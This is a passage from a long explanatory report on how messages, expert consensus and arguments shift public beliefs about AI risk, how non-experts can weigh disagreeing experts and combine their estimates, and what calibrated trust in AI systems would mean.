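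Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, so the ranking doesn't show that the public dismisses catastrophes. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence can greatly lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message, in which someone said AI was a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore".

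Intentions may be a particularly poor guide to behavior when a message is frightening. *When Fear Backfires*, which examines threatening messages in general, reports that fearful participants wanted to share more tweets but wrote fewer words about them and finished sooner. If warnings about AI have the same effect, surveys taken right after a frightening article will exaggerate how much people go on to do.

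### After the survey ends

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. Those who had read different statements no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they favored. The follow-up was probably large enough to detect the pessimistic statement's original effect of 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed a remaining effect of two or three points. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also came between the two surveys, and either might have made people forget a politician's remarks about robots.

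Outside experiments, people also hear opposing messages. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude from a review of framing research that framing effects are powerful but not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others. The AI experiments come closest to testing opposing messages when they use a single text that gives both sides. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4 points, while the average effect of the optimistic and pessimistic statements was 2 points. The difference could be chance. Roniger's mixed article also had an effect between those of the two messages it combined. So opposing messages seem to partly cancel out, at least when one calm author presents both. The result might be different with two rival politicians, since voters could just side with their own.

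Warnings moved opinion more than reassurance did in both the Georgia State and the three-country experiments. If that holds more widely, equal amounts of good and bad news about AI would still leave the public more worried. But each experiment used one text per side, and the warnings may just have been better written.

Participants might also give the answers they think the researchers want. This is most likely when someone reads an alarming text and then answers the same question again, as in Hou and colleagues' danger condition. People who had just read that AI destroys jobs were 12 points more likely to mention job losses as a reason for or against intervention, but some may only have been repeating what they had read. Yet a wish to please can't explain all the results. If it did, participants who read the optimistic statement would have supported the optimistic petition in large numbers,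 and they didn't. The statements also moved people away from their earlier opinions. The optimistic one affected mainly pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists.

Few readers study news about AI as closely as these participants had to. FrameWorks kept each message on the screen for at least 30 seconds. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, and Battiston and colleagues didn't let people continue until they had answered questions about the statement correctly. The results therefore only show how a text can affect people who take it in.

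Requiring participants to pay attention can also distort the comparison with the control group. The Georgia State team removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, leaving 829 and 877 people in the two article groups, compared with 1,330 in the control group. If the groups started out equal, more than a third of the people assigned to read an article are missing. Under the same assumption, the three-country experiment lost nearly a fifth. The missing people were probably hurried or bored, and similar people remain in the control groups. Some of the apparent effect of reading may therefore be a difference between patient and impatient people. The comparison between the optimistic and pessimistic articles is more reliable because both groups lost similar numbers.

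Real news can repeat a warning, whereas each of these experiments tested only a single reading. Coxon's warning appeared about eight weeks before the November 2026 elections, and Battiston and colleagues found no effect left after roughly that long. If the effects of headlines fade as quickly as those of the statements in that study, the first stories about his resignation would have had little influence by the time people voted, unless later stories renewed the worry. Testing that would mean sending people news about AI every week for months.

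## Do arguments and reports of what experts think change beliefs?

Telling people that experts agree changes what they think experts believe much more than it changes their own beliefs. Most of the evidence comes from studies of climate change, on which nearly all scientists agree. Experts disagree about AI risk, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that tells people about this disagreement and measures whether their beliefs change. Researchers have tested arguments about AI risk, and short written ones barely change people's average estimate of the risk.

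### The gateway belief model

A consensus message tells people what share of experts holds a view, for example that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate. According to the gateway belief model, such a message first raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate then makes them surer that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and more worried about it. These beliefs and worries in turn increase their support for action. The estimate of agreement is called the "gateway" because, in the model, the message affects everything else through it.

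van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans, who answered the same questions at the start and end of an online experiment. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, compared people who read the 97% message with a control group, in a total sample of 10,527.

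| Step | van der Linden and colleagues: average change on a 0–100 scale | Većkalov and colleagues: difference from control group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of agreement among scientists | +12.7 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | +3.9 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | +4.0 | 0.10 |
| Worry | +4.5 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | +1.7 | 0.02 |

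In the last column, 0.47 means that a typical person who read the message perceived more agreement than about 68% of the control group did. For 0.06, the figure is about 52%, and 50% would mean no effect.

The effect shrinks because each change produces a smaller change at the next step. In van der Linden and colleagues' model, a message raised people's estimate of agreement by 12.8 points. Each of those points raised belief in human causation by 0.15 points, belief that climate change is happening by 0.12 and worry by 0.07. A point of worry then raised support for action by 0.19 points, and a point of either belief raised it by 0.08. Multiplying the effects along each path, including those from belief to worry, and adding the results gives an increase in support of about half a point out of 100.

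The later steps are also harder to prove. Researchers can randomly assign who reads the message, but not whose estimate of agreement rises. People who already trust scientists might raise both their estimate and their own belief, without one causing the other. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a study of vaccination, found that consensus messages raised perceived agreement by around 10 points, but found no causal evidence that perceiving more agreement increases support for vaccination. Landrum and Slater, in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, write that researchers disagree, "sometimes vociferously", about how to study these messages.

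Većkalov and colleagues also tested a message with the added statement that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. This is closer to the question about AI because it concerns how bad a danger is rather than whether it exists. People who read the message raised their estimate of that agreement by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the control group, but there was only weak evidence that they became more likely to consider climate change a crisis themselves. Most already had a fairly accurate idea of what the experts thought, so there was little to correct.

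Consensus messages may work better when they are new to people. In the 27-country experiment, the 97% message raised estimates of agreement more among people less familiar with it. Perceived agreement also seems to matter outside climate science. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* found that it also shifted beliefs about the safety of genetically modified food. Probably few people have heard a consensus message about extinction from AI, so the effects may be somewhat larger than those in the table.

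### What agreement tells people about the experts

If 97% of scientists agree, they may be good at finding the truth, or they may all be biased in the same direction. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on how 2,545 Americans make this judgment. Participants imagined surveys in which 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, they rated their own belief in human-caused climate change and the skill and bias of scientists on both sides.

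In the control group of 847 people, who received no other information, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists. Going from an even split to 99% agreement therefore raised belief by about 12 points out of 100. Higher agreement also made scientists seem more skilled and more biased. According to the abstract, scientists' perceived credibility, mostly their perceived skill, explained up to about 40% of the effect. The detailed results vary more, with 45% in this group and 40% and 9% in two other samples.

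Participants differed a lot in ways the averages don't show. About a quarter believed less in human-caused climate change as expert agreement rose, and 54% lowered their belief when agreement went from 97% to 99%. Some may have found near-unanimity suspicious, while others probably answered imprecisely. Everyone rated all five levels of agreement, so they could see what the researchers were varying and may have given the answers that seemed logical.

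Credibility could be a bigger obstacle for AI. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys of thousands of Americans by the Annenberg Public Policy Center between 2023 and 2025. Respondents trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they worried that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. The effect of this distrust on warnings is hard to predict, because someone who distrusts AI scientists for building dangerous systems may dismiss their reassurances but believe their warnings.

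### Telling people what AI experts think

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the gateway belief model to AI in two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific agreement led people to perceive more agreement, which gave them more favorable beliefs and more hope. Those beliefs and that hope in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. The effect through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists work together effectively, and the effect through hope was stronger among people who thought they do.

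These experiments concern AI's benefits, so they don't show how people would respond to being told that experts agree about its dangers. A warning would presumably change beliefs by making people worried rather than hopeful. It would also need a true statement that most experts accept. More than three-quarters of Field's experts agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", so that statement might qualify, but no particular estimate of the probability of catastrophe would.

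Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, came closer to testing whether people's beliefs follow expert predictions. They assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts about job losses from "transformative AI". According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each text described experts predicting that AI could replace workers such as software engineers, teachers and nurses. The predicted date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the text.

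Taken together, the three texts made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology. But earlier dates for the job losses generally didn't make people more concerned than later ones, although the date should matter a great deal to a worker. Someone who was 50 at the time of the March 2024 survey would be 52 when the jobs disappeared in one version and 86 in another. None of the texts changed support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

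People seem to have responded to the news that experts expect job losses, but not to the predicted date. They may have ignored the date or found 2026 too soon to believe. According to UC Merced, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, and the researchers suggest that it may have seemed more credible. That is weak evidence, because two texts with almost the same effect can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Menon and Zhang didn't test how credible people found the forecasts.

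### Telling people that experts disagree

No one has tested whether the public would follow expert disagreement about AI risk. Researchers could do this with a simple experiment, telling one group that the median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5%, telling another how widely the estimates vary, and telling a third nothing. Until someone does, the best evidence comes from other fields.

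Gustafson and Rice (2020) examined 48 experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*. Most of the negative effects, such as weaker belief and lower credibility, came from experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement among scientists. They found no positive effect of disagreement, while error ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or none. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and also found that communicating disagreement had a small negative effect, of 0.12 standard deviations.

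Even a small minority of dissenting experts can affect what people think. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen in which people supported environmental policies less if they heard that 80% of scientists agreed, rather than 98%. The paper also reanalyzes two experiments on misinformation. In the smaller one, 207 Americans read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. A week later, half of them saw a debunked petition in which more than 31,000 supposed scientists denied this. Those who saw the petition then estimated agreement at 83% on average, and the others at 90%.

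A list of signatures doesn't show how many scientists refused to sign, but readers evidently infer from it what the whole profession thinks. Open letters about AI could have a similar effect, even when the signatures are real. A reader who sees hundreds of AI scientists warning of extinction may conclude that nearly all AI scientists expect it.

In the climate experiments, news of dissent weakens belief in a claim that nearly all experts accept. Reporting disagreement about AI wouldn't necessarily make people less worried, because the effect should depend on what they believed beforehand. Learning that experts are split gives people who are sure AI is harmless a reason to worry more, and people who are sure it will kill everyone a reason to worry less. If both groups moved toward the middle, the public's average might not change, and a researcher who looked only at averages would miss that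 people had changed their minds.

How journalists present the disagreement could also matter. They could write that experts are fighting over AI or that experts' estimates run from below 1% to 99%. Numerical ranges did no harm in the experiments that Gustafson and Rice reviewed, but that finding may not apply to this range. An error range usually expresses how precisely scientists have measured something, while this one exists because the experts disagree. Readers who took it for measurement error would misunderstand it.

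Readers may pay little attention to why a dissenter disagrees. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 320 people. Each participant read 16 short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and someone else called it debatable. People trusted the scientist more when the critic worked in a different field. Psychology students also rated the scientist as slightly more trustworthy when the critic had a vested interest (6.3 out of 10, compared with 6.0 when the critic had none), but the other two samples largely ignored vested interests. That matters for AI because some of its most prominent experts are company executives with a lot of money at stake. Every article included a critic, though, so the experiments can't show the effect of disagreement itself.

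### Arguments about extinction

Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested whether arguments change people's beliefs about AI risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes their four polls of about 570 Americans in total, with 500 in the largest. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again. In the largest poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

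As a control, Grace and Young used an irrelevant "argument" that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Two of the ten real arguments did worse than the control at raising estimates, and participants found only two more compelling than it. Some answers were also hard to understand. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. With about 45 people per argument, the ranking of the arguments is mostly guesswork, and the overall increase is only a little more than chance could easily produce.

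Counterarguments had a clearer effect. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split that uneven would occur in only about one in 80 polls. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives an idea of what participants were weighing. One argument is that people who gain much more power from AI may choose futures that others would consider catastrophic. A counterargument is that this applies to anything that gives people power, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. A reader who had never considered the question could reasonably find the objection as convincing as the argument. But participants may also have reacted to the existence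 of objections without judging how good they were. One commenter suggested testing this by adding a reply to each counterargument.

The answer format also affected people's estimates. Participants answered with a text box, a slider or buttons for ranges such as 5–25%. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit exactly the same point twice. Those with buttons gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because the options "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem acceptable. The average change of 1.3 points after reading an argument is small, given how much the format alone can shift estimates.

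The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising participants' estimates of extinction risk, though people who worry about extinction often rely on it in public. A commenter offered the good explanation that most participants would have had to lower their estimates to agree with the experts. The argument mentioned that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, but across the polls, participants' median estimate before reading anything was 11%, and the average was 24%.

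If that is right, the argument failed to alarm people because they followed the experts. An accurate report of the median expert's view could then make much of the public less worried about extinction, at least those who answer with percentages. But the 5% figure might have acted only as an anchor, with the same effect whatever its source. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same figure and attributing it to AI experts in only one of them.

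### A talk at Harvard

A much longer presentation seems to have had a larger effect, though on a much less typical audience. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the subject with Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk*, by Soares and Kestin, compares the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event.

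The jump in the median estimate from 50% to 70% makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 chose the same range. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, so there was little room for an increase. Afterward, 96% agreed.

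*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the largest changes among people who knew the least about the arguments. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about them, 9 raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Newcomers may have changed their views more because they had the most to learn from the arguments. They may also have had weaker opinions and been more willing to go along with a confident speaker.

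Kestin raised objections, including that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. In the AI Impacts poll, people who saw counterarguments mostly lowered their estimates, while at Harvard most of those who changed their estimates raised them. Soares could answer the objections, which no one could do in the poll's written format, and the Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. The audience's average confidence in their estimates also rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, so hearing both sides doesn't seem to have made them less sure.

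The survey had no control group, so nobody knows how much estimates would have changed if the same audience had heard a skeptic or a talk about something else. Some people may have felt pressure to give a higher answer after hearing Soares, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the results exaggerate its effect. The question also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates both times.

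## Whom should a non-expert believe when experts disagree about AI risk?

A non-expert has no reliable way to tell which experts are right about AI catastrophe. People are commonly advised to follow the majority or the best qualified, but the answer then depends on who counts as an expert. Forecasting records help with questions about the next few years of AI progress, but much less with catastrophe. The most sensible course is probably to consider a wide range of estimates and look for decisions that would make sense across the whole range.

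In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a novice who hears two experts contradict each other on a subject where he has no opinion of his own, or none he trusts, so he can't check their answers against what he knows. Goldman compares him to a juror who didn't see the crime and has to choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that might similarly help the novice judge the experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

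### Arguments

Novices often can't judge for themselves whether an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion, because many premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only experts can tell whether they are true. One example is the claim that a training method gives an AI the goals its makers intended. But the case for catastrophe also depends on how governments would respond to early accidents, and a well-read voter may understand that about as well as a computer scientist does.

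Non-experts can also check an argument's logic. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) quotes the objection that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events, any of which might not happen. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 3% chance, compared with about 59% if each step has a 90% chance. Non-experts can see that the objection is logically sound, but how far it lowers the risk depends on numbers that the experts dispute.

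A non-expert can judge experts indirectly by watching them argue. If one rebuts every point and the other has no reply, the first probably knows more, even if the listener can't judge the rebuttals. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise because people can learn to give them as a debating skill. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, each side could summarize the other's case well and hardly anyone changed their mind, so an observer would have had little reason to prefer either. Most people never see an exchange like that and instead read a sentence or two from each side in a news story.

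### Why headcounts mislead

Counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a non-expert thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that each expert is twice as likely to warn of the danger if it is real as if it isn't. One warning doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. Ten independent warnings double them ten times, to 1,024 to 9, or 99%. But if nine of the ten experts just repeat the first, the probability stays at 18%.

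Goldman proves a more general version. Once expert X has warned of a danger, agreement from expert Y multiplies the odds by this ratio:

(chance that Y agrees with X if the danger is real) ÷ (chance that Y agrees with X if it isn't)

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the ratio of the two chances is 1 and Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right. This holds even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right. That can happen because Y has separate evidence, or because Y checks X's reasons and might have found a mistake.

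Experts on AI catastrophe have little independent evidence, since nobody has observed one. They rely on a fairly small stock of arguments and precedents, and they read one another. When several of Jacob Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic said they shared his fear, they added less evidence than the same number of strangers would have. Their agreement is still some evidence if they had tested his reasoning. Skeptics' views aren't fully independent either. Many superforecasters start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and if that is a bad guide to AI, it will mislead all of them.

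In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower could add evidence in at least one way. Someone who is good at choosing whom to follow is more likely to pick an expert who is right, so her choice is evidence for that expert's view even if she never checks the reasoning. This would help a novice only if he had grounds to think the followers had chosen well.

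The result of a headcount on AI risk also depends on how high an expert's estimate of the risk must be to count as worried. In the AI Impacts survey, at least half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 5% or more, but as few as 38% put it at 10% or more.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, because an institution awards them when its own experts are satisfied that someone has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. But according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so no university can certify that someone has mastered one. Prestige in AI research doesn't settle whom to believe either. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, yet *The Economics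 of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of that probability as 0% and Hinton's as about 50%.

*AI Risk Skepticism* argues that most AI researchers are the wrong experts because they don't work on safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. That is reasonable, but nobody can prove skill at predicting AI catastrophe the way a cybersecurity expert can prove hers, by breaking into the developer's system. Safety researchers were far more worried than others in Field's survey. Before accepting them as the right experts, a non-expert would have to decide that their subject is sound, which is part of what the experts disagree about.

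In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that expertise protects much against bias, because experts are vulnerable to nearly the same cognitive biases as novices. The AI Impacts results give this some support, since naming a specific danger seems to have raised researchers' estimates, much as it raises the public's concern.

An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they expected to do well, so the gap doesn't prove bias, but a patient would be right to be wary.

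Experts on AI risk have interests that could bias them in different directions. Executives gain if investors think their products are immensely powerful and if regulators think they are safe. Safety researchers often depend on donors who take catastrophe seriously, and researchers who study bias compete with safety researchers for money and attention. When two experts who disagree both have something to gain, a novice learns little from comparing their interests unless one clearly has more at stake.

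People who speak against their own interests are easier to believe. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, so marketing is an unlikely explanation for his warning. That is good evidence that he is sincere but not that he is right. Goldman thinks the hardest bias for a novice to detect is one that most of a field shares. If everybody in a field exaggerates the strength of its findings to attract funding, asking a second member for confirmation won't help.

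### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people can't check this today, but anyone in the city on that day will be able to see whether it was right. If an astronomer has predicted many earlier eclipses correctly, it makes sense to believe her about this one.

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and even waiting until 2100 might not settle who was right. The chance of no catastrophe by then is 80% if the true risk is 20%, and 99.88% if it is 0.12%. Someone who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely to be correct, and learned only that no catastrophe had happened by 2100, should then think the lower one 56% likely to be correct.

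Short-term questions are more informative because forecasts about them can be checked. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored forecasts experts and superforecasters made in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

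| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

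The experts did better, though they also gave each result less than an even chance. But the same general improvement in language models probably explains most of the four results, so these aren't four independent successes. A person who expected that improvement would have done well on all four.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters had, and they were further off. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about progress in their own fields, and the more optimistic forecasts turned out to be more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture.

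Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. On near-term questions, a non-expert should trust the median forecast of such a group over a favorite expert or a hunch.

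The scores don't show whom to believe about catastrophe, because the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Forecasting skill could still matter, since 38 questions, many about other subjects, may be too few to separate skill from luck.

There is also good reason to expect the link to be weak. A person forecasting a test score mainly has to judge how fast AI will improve, while a person forecasting a catastrophe also has to judge what powerful AI systems would do, whether people would notice a problem in time and whether they could stop it. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides agreed on how likely AI was to surpass human thinking by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe differed more than 160-fold.

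Superforecasters who underestimated AI progress should still raise their risk estimates somewhat. They did so when the tournament's organizers asked them to assume transformative AI by 2070, but their estimates stayed below the experts'. More tournament questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

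### Splitting the difference

A non-expert who can't choose between two experts might try to combine their estimates. The final medians of the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, 20% and 0.12%, show how much depends on the method. (Neither group was a typical sample, so no combination of the two numbers is an estimate of what experts in general think.)

The simplest method is the plain average: (20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2 = 10.06%, or about 10.1%.

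Another is the geometric mean of the odds:

1. Convert each probability to odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 0.12% chance is odds of about 1 to 832.
2. Multiply 4 by 832 and take the square root, which gives about 57.7.
3. Convert odds of 1 to 57.7 back into a probability: 1 ÷ 58.7, or about 1.7%.

So two reasonable ways of giving both groups equal weight produce answers that differ sixfold. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average for cases where one expert is right and there is no way to tell which. The risk is then equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, and 10.1% is the correct summary. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that the geometric mean is better justified when experts interpret the same evidence differently. One advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether people combine their estimates before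 or after learning something new.

Suppose both groups learn of evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their estimates rise to 71% and 1.2%, for a plain average of 36%. But if the groups average their estimates before taking the evidence into account, they get 53%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 15% in either order. A defender of the plain average can reply that the evidence also makes the concerned group more likely to be right, so the two groups no longer deserve equal weight. Adjusting the weights accordingly gives 53% in both orders.

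The methods also treat extreme estimates differently. If the skeptics lowered their estimate from 0.12% to one in a million, the plain average would stay at about 10%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. This sensitivity is useful if the skeptics have learned something important, but it also gives one overconfident person enormous influence. Taken literally, LeCun's estimate of 0% makes any geometric mean that includes it zero, even if a hundred other experts say 50%.

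Dietrich and List recommend a third method, multiplicative pooling, when experts have different evidence. The combined estimate can then be higher or lower than any expert's own. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who both start at 50%, gather evidence independently and arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence cuts the odds to a third, so together it cuts them to a ninth, which leaves a 10% chance. The result depends on where the experts started. If both had risen to 25% from 10%, the combined estimate would be 50%.

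| Method | When it makes sense | Result for 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | One group is right, and nobody can tell which | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | Both groups have the same evidence but interpret it differently | 1.7% |
| Multiplicative, starting from 50% | Each group has its own evidence | 0.03% |
| Multiplicative, starting from 1% | Each group has its own evidence | 2.9% |
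| Multiplicative, starting from 0.1% | Each group has its own evidence | 23% |

The participants in the collaboration spent eight weeks sharing their evidence, which makes the multiplicative method the worst fit and favors the geometric mean. But the two sides had very different pictures of how quickly the world changes, and if only one picture is right, the plain average is better. Some commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* favor the geometric mean or the median because both have beaten the plain average on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Those questions had known answers, though, and the best method for them may not be best for an unprecedented disaster.

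Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no single method works for every occasion. One alternative they discuss is to keep a range, here 0.12% to 20%. A range is enough for some decisions. If a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.05%, both groups should support it. If the threshold is 5%, the groups should disagree, and a politician who calls the risk "about 10%" has decided in favor of the safeguard by choosing the plain average.

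### What experts have no special authority to decide

Even a perfect estimate of the risk wouldn't settle whether people should accept it. Suppose two women both believe that AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. One has a disease that AI might help cure and wants research to go faster. The other thinks nobody has the right to gamble with her grandchildren's lives. They agree on every fact an expert could give them, and a computer scientist has no special authority to say which of them is right.

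How much risk a person will accept can matter more than which experts she believes. Price's very crude limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end the human species was one in 10 million, and even the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% is 12,000 times higher. A person who shares that limit should object to the risk whichever group she believes. Someone who thinks AI could save millions of lives might accept a 0.12% risk but not a 20% risk, so his view would depend heavily on which group he believes.

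Pew found that experts are far more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally, so they may also judge the trade-off differently. That is a reason not to leave the decision to experts, even if their forecasts are excellent. Thomas and Buckmaster note in *Expertise and public policy* that policymakers increasingly rely on experts, while people question expert claims more than ever. A Reuters Institute paper (2026) likewise argues that expertise both enables and undermines democracy.

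This argument against deference applies to values, not forecasts. A voter who rejects all expert estimates still needs some idea of the risk to decide whether it is acceptable, and members of the public forecast much worse than the tournament's participants did.

Some forecasts, however, contain value judgments. Existential risk covers more than extinction, and people can disagree about what else counts as losing humanity's future. For example, two forecasters could both expect that in 2100 AI systems will run the world and everyone will live comfortably but have no say in anything important, yet give opposite answers about the chance of an existential catastrophe.

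## What would calibrated public trust in AI systems be?

Many people already have to decide whether to follow a chatbot's advice or ride in a driverless car, though most will never have to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Their trust is calibrated if it matches how well the system does the job, so a calibrated public's trust would vary by system and task. Crash records give a rough idea of how much to trust driverless cars. How much to trust a system to make unbiased decisions depends on what counts as fair, and there is no record for judging how much to trust AI systems not to cause a catastrophe.

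### Trusting a system and trusting the people behind it

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. This trust concerns one agent and one goal, so it differs from a belief about AI risk. A programmer can put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and still sensibly trust an AI to find errors in her code, because the AI she fears is a more powerful one that doesn't exist yet. Likewise, most heavy users of AI in Annenberg's survey expected it to harm employment.

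Trust also differs from reliance, which is behavior. A nurse may trust an AI tool but ignore it because it takes too long to open, or distrust it but follow it because the hospital requires her to.

Some philosophers would say that nobody can trust a car. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Katherine Hawley's view that trust involves a commitment. A man who counts on a friend to bring him lunch, though she never agreed to, is only relying on her. If they had planned to eat together, he would be trusting her and could reasonably feel betrayed if she brought nothing. A car makes no commitments, but the company that runs it does, so on Hawley's view a passenger relies on the car and trusts the company.

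Even on a looser definition, people need to judge AI systems and companies separately. The 74% of Americans with little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies could be right about the leaders and still underrate some of their products. Lee and See cite research on human relationships that found no reliable link between someone's general trust and their trust in a particular partner.

Distrust of a company is a good reason for caution about future versions of its products, because the company can change them quickly. A safety record only covers software that has already run. The next version's safety depends on how the company tests it and whether a regulator would notice poor testing.

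### Well-placed trust

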